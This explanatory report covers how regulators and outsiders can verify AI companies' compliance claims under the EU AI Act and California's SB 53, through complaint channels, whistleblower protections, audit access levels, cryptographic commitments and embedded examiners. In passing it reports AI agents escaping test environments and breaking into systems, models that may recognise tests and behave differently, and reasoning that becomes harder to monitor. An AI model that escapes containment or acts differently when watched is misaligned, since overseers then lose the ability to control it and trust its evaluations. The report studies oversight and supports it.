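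The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is the only channel open to everyone, but it tells people not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. A photographer who can prove that a public summary is missing therefore has no formal channel. The photographer could use the tool if ChatGPT's images carried no machine-readable mark, because ChatGPT is an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model.

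Article 85 of the Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". But the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and it does not accept such complaints through its form. An outsider can still write to the Office or publish the finding.

Publishing findings may prompt regulators to act. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published their training-data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab had published a list of missing summaries less than three weeks earlier. The Commission may not have used the list, but its contact with developers shows that the Office acts on gaps that outsiders can find.

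Some rightsholders may also qualify as downstream companies. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company can use the channel to complain about copyright policies and public summaries, as well as the documentation it needs for its own product. A newspaper that has built a reader assistant on a model could therefore complain if the model's provider has not published a summary.

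The complaint would carry some risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the company complained about can get access to it as part of its defence. A small firm may not want to accuse a supplier it depends on, so few complaints wouldn't be good evidence that downstream companies are satisfied.

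#### What to put in a complaint

A downstream provider's complaint must at least name the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the model provider broke them, according to Article 89 at ai-act-law.eu. The company must also explain why it counts as a downstream provider.

A good complaint also names the record that the Office should ask for. A customer could write, "On 3 November 2026 we asked for the context length and input formats of this model, which we need for integration. The provider has signed the Transparency chapter, which allows 14 days. We had no reply by 5 December. Our emails are attached, and the provider's support log should show the same dates." The Office can check this claim with one request for the log, but it would have little to check if the complaint said only that "the provider ignores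 its customers".

### What the Commission has asked so far

The requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). They were titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

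Virkkunen told Euractiv what the requests covered. On safety, the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

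Some providers did not receive the August safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A provider that received none may therefore have been more open than others.

In October, Commissioner Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies remain unnamed. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures about the summer's break-ins insufficient.

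The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Both companies have replied. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December. As of 6 December, there was no public record of preliminary findings, a fine under Article 101 or the companies' answers. The absence of a fine is weak evidence that the companies complied, because the procedure left hardly any time to impose one by then.

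The Act may also not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape a test environment. At least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased, and the Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the market. If the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, the Office could receive complete answers about it and still find no infringement.

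### When the regulator knows and the public doesn't

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a regulator can know about an incident before the public does. According to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. This contradicts the complaint by Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post. Benifei himself may still have learned of it that way, since the Commission doesn't have to pass such reports on to members of Parliament. OpenAI's compliance with the Code's five-day limit is still "not shown", because a report made before publication could still have missed that deadline.

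Suppose the Office asks a provider for its crawler's logs, finds that the crawler obeyed every opt-out and moves on. The provider's claim to obey opt-outs has then passed a much better check than an outsider could carry out. Now suppose the logs show thousands of violations, and the provider quietly fixes the crawler during a compliance dialogue. In both cases, the public would see only that the Commission asked a question.

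Formal proceedings don't necessarily end this secrecy. Only the accused provider has a right to see the file, and only after it has received the preliminary findings. The European Commission's procedural rules don't require it to publish a fine, a binding commitment or a decision to close a case. But they let companies mark business secrets in a decision, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish edited versions of some decisions.

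A checker should therefore record a request as "asked on this date, outcome not shown". The request barely changes the likelihood that a particular company complies, since so many companies received one. A company's statement that it has answered all the Office's questions is another self-declaration. The checker can usefully ask whether the Office has closed the matter in writing and whether the company will publish the letter.

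### People inside the company

An employee can know things that aren't in any public document, such as whether a test took place or whether managers overruled its result. But the employee may have seen only part of what happened, or may have a grievance, so a checker should ask what the person saw directly, when it happened and which record would confirm it. Identifying the record helps even if the checker can't get it, because the AI Office can obtain it.

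People with a professional connection to a provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. They should receive feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Insiders are therefore the only group with a timetable for feedback, but that feedback does not go to the public.

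#### What the law protects

Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. Before then, according to eucrim, people who reported such breaches were protected mainly by the Office keeping their identities confidential. The directive bans retaliation against employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. It covers disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public was in imminent danger.

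The directive takes effect through the national laws of the member states, but many of the people who build the most advanced models work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but may not be able to use European law to challenge a dismissal.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

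But "covered employee" means someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who finds that the company never paid for a test it claims to have commissioned would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

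SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. Eligible recipients include the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists, outside evaluators or the AI Office. Other laws may protect some disclosures to those excluded, so anyone considering one should get legal advice first.

#### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

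The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts partly overlap, because Korbak could have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. To judge whether the rule was the real reason, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same policy. Without that evidence, the company's motive is "not shown".

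The case still matters to anyone who relies on outside evaluators, because METR is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists. If staff believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, they may say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Readers of any later evaluation of OpenAI should check whether the evaluators could talk to staff privately and whether the company had agreed in writing what staff could share.

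### Is enforcement too slow?

Critics want the Commission to move faster and do more of its own checking. 高 reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders in an open letter to ensure full enforcement, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

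Pour Demain had already found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain also helped write the open letter, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

The European Commission calls compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. It says it has been receiving information from providers since 2025 and has put in place the structures and skills it needs for enforcement. It can also draw on outside help from the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

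It is only partly fair to call the Commission slow. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, which is quick for a regulator. Dialogue can also get a security flaw fixed sooner than a case that ends up in court. But more than three months after those requests, the Commission still hadn't opened formal proceedings over incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted.

The staffing criticism is stronger where the Office has to test models instead of reading documents. A small team can compare a policy with a template, but evaluating a model from the inside takes scarce specialists. Outside experts can do some of this work, but many people with the right experience gained it by working with providers, and the Commission has to consider any contracts the experts have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. There is no public record yet of the Office using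 its power to evaluate a model, so outsiders can't tell whether it has enough people to do so.

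## What access would settle the remaining claims

Public documents and outside tests leave six subjects largely unsettled: a model's training data, the computation used to train it, the evaluations before its release, the security of its weights, the company's incidents and its internal use of models. An investigator should request the least access that would settle a claim, because each extra file an examiner opens could leak, and a broad request gives the company a better reason to refuse.

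### Levels of access

The argument for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers. With "white-box" access, an auditor can also inspect the weights, watch the model's internal activity and train the model further. "Grey-box" access gives part of this, such as the probability the model assigns to each word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

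Testing a model with prompts can show that it fails, but not that it never fails, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with only black-box access can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A company that knows the test prompts can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.

White-box access makes searching for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. A little further training can also bring back abilities that safety training had hidden. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to decide how to count dangerous tasks that the model refused. An examiner who trained a copy to stop refusing would have had far fewer of those cases to interpret.

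A model's internal activity can provide evidence that its answers alone can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Prompting the chatbot can only produce examples of answers that are or aren't tailored. If a program can't determine from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't tailoring its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

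*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access works on any model, carries less risk than stronger access and gives evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper overstates its case when it calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, since a provider or a model may recognise a test and behave differently. But an examiner who studied the weights and never used the product could also miss problems. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the second does not settle when an auditor needs more than prompts.

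To check a compliance claim about anything other than a model's output, an auditor needs more than that output. The weights usually wouldn't help, because they don't list the training data or show when a safety test was run. A complete copy of a model would settle almost none of the six subjects, while a few internal records could settle large parts of most of them.

Experience since 2024 supports the case for letting outsiders read company records. METR could compare the public and private wording of Anthropic's August risk report only because the company let it read both. According to Brinsa, METR thought that calling the speed-up "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording. Nobody could have discovered the difference by examining the model's weights. However, METR was studying the company's research, so its work doesn't show how much white-box access adds to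 a test of a model.

Deep access didn't remove the need for judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain.

Interviews help an examiner learn which records exist and why staff made particular decisions, though their answers still need support from records. An examiner with a continuing presence at the provider can learn more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. They may see an event before anyone decides whether to record it, whereas a later request for documents can only produce what was recorded.

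### The least access for each claim

| Claim | Least access that would settle most of it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The public summary omits no major source of training data | The list of files that the training jobs read, and logs linking those jobs to the released model | Where suppliers got their data |
| Training used less than a stated amount of computation | Job logs and a full inventory of chips | Work on computers that the company didn't disclose |
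| The company evaluated the model before release | Dated logs of every test run, samples of the results and an identifier for the model version | Whether the tests were good enough |
| The company protects its weights as it says | Inspection of storage systems and access logs, and permission to attempt a break-in | Whether an undetected thief already has a copy |
| The company reported every serious incident | Alert logs, incident records and private interviews with the staff who handle them | Incidents that nobody noticed |
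| Only a few employees use an unreleased model | Usage logs for each account, including automated ones | Use through shared accounts |

None of these requests requires an examiner to take away a copy of the weights. Even the security check only tests how they are protected.

For training data, the examiner should start with the files and check that each major source appears in the summary. A rightsholder who only wants to know whether a book was used needs much less access. An auditor could watch the company search its training files for several passages from the book, then report only whether they were there. Several short passages are better than one long one, because the company may have cleaned or shortened the text before training.

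A rough estimate is often enough for computation. Take an invented company that trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the job logs show that the chips averaged 40% of that speed. The total is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The total is above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. Even if the examiner doubts the 40% figure, the total would fall below the threshold only if the true figure was below about 26%. Electricity bills are a useful check because another company issues them. The public needs to learn only whether the model was above or below the threshold.

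Evaluation logs have to cover every run. Otherwise, a company could test a model ten times, keep only the best result, and produce a genuine, time-stamped log that is still misleading. For incidents, the examiner should start with the raw alerts, because the incident file contains only the events that someone chose to include.

Usage logs would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A daily count of the employees and automated agents using the model would have shown how widely OpenAI had deployed it internally. Someone would still have had to decide what "large-scale" meant, but both sides would have had the same usage figures.

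Outsiders could settle most of the claims about training data, computation and evaluations in a short visit. A continuing presence is easier to justify for incidents and internal use, where the main worry is that the company never records them.

### Examining secrets without taking them away

Companies have reason to worry about white-box audits, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce that risk.

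The technical option is a remote connection that runs the examiner's tests on the company's machines and returns only the results. The examiner can study the model's internal activity but can't download the weights. In one version, the examiner develops the tests on a mock model and mock data that the company supplies, then submits them to run on the real model and data.

Test results can reveal a model's weights even when the weights themselves are hidden. For example, one unit in a model might multiply two inputs by two secret weights and add the products. An examiner who enters 1 and 0 gets the first weight, and entering 0 and 1 gives the second. A real model is far larger and more complicated, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements could allow a similar reconstruction. Sharing a small part of the weights, by contrast, is unlikely to pose a significant risk. The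 researchers suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a company objects to a request. If the company could settle these disputes itself, it could refuse any test by calling it dangerous.

Examiners can instead work in a secure room at the company, using its computers with no outside connection and taking away only approved notes. This gives them more freedom than a remote connection, but they have to travel. On-site inspection has a precedent in nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Someone has to check the notes for secrets before the examiners take them out of the room. If the company does that, the examiner should keep a sealed original so that a regulator can later see what the company removed.

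Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and penalties for misusing what an examiner learns. Financial auditors already work under such rules. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of passing on know-how than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good answer to the claim that any outside access is too dangerous, though giving more people access may still add risk.

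Even in a secure room, the company controls the computer, so it could show the examiner an altered log or a different model from the one it released.

### Fixing a record in advance

A cryptographic commitment helps outsiders detect altered records. The company calculates a short code from a record and publishes the code while keeping the record secret. When it later reveals the record, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the published code.

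A toy version is small enough to check with a calculator. In May, a company tests a model, which fails three tests. The company writes down 3, adds a secret random digit, 7, and gets 37. It then raises 2 to the power of 37, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, which mathematicians write as:

2³⁷ mod 101 = 55

The company publishes 55. In October it reveals 37 to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and gets 55 again. To claim falsely that the model had failed no tests, the company would need a number from 00 to 09 that also gives 55. Those ten numbers give 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54 and 7, so none of them would work. No other false result would work either, because every number from 0 to 99 gives a different remainder.

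The random digit keeps the number of failures secret. Without it, an outsider could find that number by trying the ten possible digits. Even with it, an outsider could try all 100 combinations of the two digits, so real commitments use random numbers too long to guess. They also use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character code that changes if even a comma in the file changes.

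A company can commit to a model's weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of them at release. An examiner in a secure room can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The examiner also has to compare the model's answers with those from the public service to check that customers are getting the same model.

#### What a matching code can't show

In the example, the auditor learns that the company wrote 37 by May and hasn't changed it since, but not that the model failed three tests. The code would still match if the model had failed five and the company had written down 3, or if the company had run a second set of tests, with worse results, and never recorded them.

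A dishonest company could also publish several codes and later reveal only the most flattering record. In May it might publish 55 and 27 (the code for 07) without saying what either stands for, and in October reveal only the record behind 27. A public register with numbered entries would prevent this if the company had to label each entry and eventually show an auditor the records behind all of them.

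Commitments are still useful because they force a company to settle on its account of events before it knows which model will become controversial or which tests an auditor will ask about. An employee who knows the account is false can also point to a version that the company can't quietly change.

One code can cover millions of records. The company combines the codes for individual records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. The company can prove that a record was among a million by revealing only that record and about 20 intermediate codes. An auditor can therefore wait until the company has published the final code, then pick records at random and check them against other evidence.

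### Proving facts about training and computation

A commitment to a list of training files doesn't prove that the company trained the released model on those files. An auditor can test this by rerunning parts of the training. The company saves copies of the model at regular points during training and commits to them, along with the order in which it used the data. The auditor then picks a few saved copies at random, reruns the training from each one to the next, and checks whether the result agrees with the copy the company saved.

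Suppose the training run has 1,000 stretches of equal length and the auditor repeats 20 of them, using 2% of the original computation. If the company used undisclosed data in 100 stretches, the auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If it did so in only ten, the chance falls to about 18%, and raising it to 95% would mean repeating around 260 stretches, more than a quarter of the run. This method could expose a large undisclosed source but is poorly suited to finding a single undisclosed book.

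The auditor also can't demand an exact match, because different chips can round the same calculation slightly differently, and accepting a near match leaves some room for forgery. The last saved copy also has to be the model the company released. Otherwise, the company could have trained the model further on something else after the part the auditor checked.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reveal even less, because they let a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without showing the data. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle to proving how a leading model was trained.

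The chip receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would give an auditor a figure for total computation without revealing the training code. The auditor would still need purchase records, data-centre contracts and perhaps a physical count to rule out the use of other chips. All of this may be worth the expense between governments that expect each other to cheat. Checking job logs and electricity bills will usually be a better way to spend the money when the aim is to find out whether an ordinary provider has passed a legal threshold.

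### Current proposals

The November open letter to EU leaders comes closest to requesting the access in the table. It calls for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. According to Uuk, its signatories also want the Commission to be ready to follow information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office already has broad powers to demand records and examine models, so for this it mainly needs people, tools and a routine.

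Hungary has proposed giving examiners earlier access to AI models. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the country's October discussion paper proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model. The Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive had made similar suggestions, but said voluntary commitments weren't enough.

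*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then included embedded evaluators and auditing among five principles for legislation. The main difference between these proposals and Hungary's plan is the power to stop a model. That power would probably need new law, and it would be hard to use on models under development in the United States without American cooperation.

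Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, starts from this approach. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation on incidents would help most with the claims here, particularly if the state could ask for alert logs as well as the company's account.

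Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the points at which a provider must make a safety judgement. The AI Office would own the taxonomy, which could follow the Code's stages from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would record what they decided at each point and the principles behind it, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide. For example, OpenAI released Astra even though monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and it treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Under the taxonomy, OpenAI would have to present that as a decision, and the Office could compare it with other providers' decisions.

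| Proposal | Trade secrets | Theft of weights | Cost | Examiners growing close to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to verify claims | Job logs show how a company spends its computing power | Low risk if examiners work on the company's machines | Specialists, travel and some computing | Manageable if visits are short and teams change |
| EU safety teams inside companies | Teams would see unreleased work every day | More people with regular access | Staff at every company all year | The most serious risk |
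| Stronger assessment and incident reporting in California | Incident details could reveal security flaws | Low for reports, higher for tests of models | Depends on how many reports the state investigates | Staff may move between the state and companies |
| Public taxonomy of decisions | Reasons for a decision could reveal a method | None | Low | Low, but companies would describe their own choices |

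The taxonomy is the cheapest and safest of the four, but it produces only the company's own declarations. A company could record a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the real decision, and an examiner would need emails or minutes from when the decision was made to detect this. The taxonomy would still help by showing which emails to request.

The need to protect trade secrets is a stronger reason not to publish records than not to let an examiner read them, as Anthropic accepts in its arrangement with evaluators. Other providers could still object that a government team might pass their secrets to a European competitor. Confidentiality rules would need to cover what examiners do after they leave the job.

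Salaries for a safety team would be small by the industry's standards. A team of 40, with five people at each of eight companies, would cost €10 million a year at an assumed €250,000 per person. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, or about $400 million a year between them.

Finding the 40 people would be harder. That is a quarter of the 160 staff Pour Demain thinks the AI Office needs for all its work on general-purpose models. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a researcher at the think tank Interface says the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Many move to the United States for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels. The EU could get more from a small staff by starting with computing logs and evaluation records, which it could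 check without placing someone in every company.

A team that stays in one company may also start to see problems the way the company's staff do. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Hungary's plan would give the team legal authority, which could prevent a company from revoking its access, but the plan might make conflicts of interest worse. If the team's experts helped choose a safeguard, they would later be assessing their own advice.

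The EU could reduce this risk by separating advisers from assessors, moving assessors to another company every year or two, and barring them from jobs at companies they have just examined. If a regulator funded evaluators through a fee on all large providers, they also wouldn't lose income by criticising their hosts. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

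EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests also help protect against examiners who favor the company. If the first team saves its prompts, settings, raw results and the code for the model version, a second team with no ties to the company can run the same test. Both the first team and the company would then need to explain any large difference in the results.
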